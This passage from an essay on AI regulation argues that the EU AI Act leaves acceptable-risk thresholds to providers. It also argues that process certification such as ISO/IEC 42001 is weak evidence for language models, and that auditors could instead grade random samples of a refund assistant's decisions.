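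Ferrario and Hatherley similarly argue, though with less concern, that the Act uses correct functioning in a particular context as a regulatory proxy for trustworthiness. The same criticism applies to dependability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or severe than is acceptable. Under the Act, the provider makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, and the people who bear the risk may have no part in it.

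One argument for a threshold of acceptable risk is that a regulator must either allow a company to sell a product or forbid it. People can also state, dispute and revise such a threshold, whereas a law that required the public to feel trust would reward good advertising. These are convincing reasons to have a threshold, but they do not justify leaving it to providers and technical committees. NIST recommends that a broad set of interested parties inform the decision to deploy a system.

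By the test of warranted trust described earlier, a CE mark justifies trust in a system only if a worse system would probably have failed to get the mark. This is hard to establish for a hiring system that its own provider has assessed against an undefined "appropriate" level.

### Certifying the process

An audit can also find every document in order and miss that the system performs badly. For example, an organisation can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, by showing that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and reviews its work. The certificate applies to this management system, so the airline could hold one while its assistant got 2% of refunds wrong, provided that it had followed its own procedures for finding and correcting mistakes.

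Following a process is weaker evidence about a language model than about aircraft software. Aviation regulators also rely on process, but decades of service records show that the methods used to develop aircraft software work. Developers of language models have no such records. Process audits are still useful because good procedures help an organisation notice when its system changes, which a single test cannot do.

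Auditors can measure ordinary failures directly as well as review processes. An auditor of the refund assistant could draw 3,000 completed requests at random, have trained staff grade them, and report the number of mistakes along with the model version and the dates. At two minutes per request, the grading would take 100 hours. The airline, its passengers and a court could then compare the result with a stated limit.
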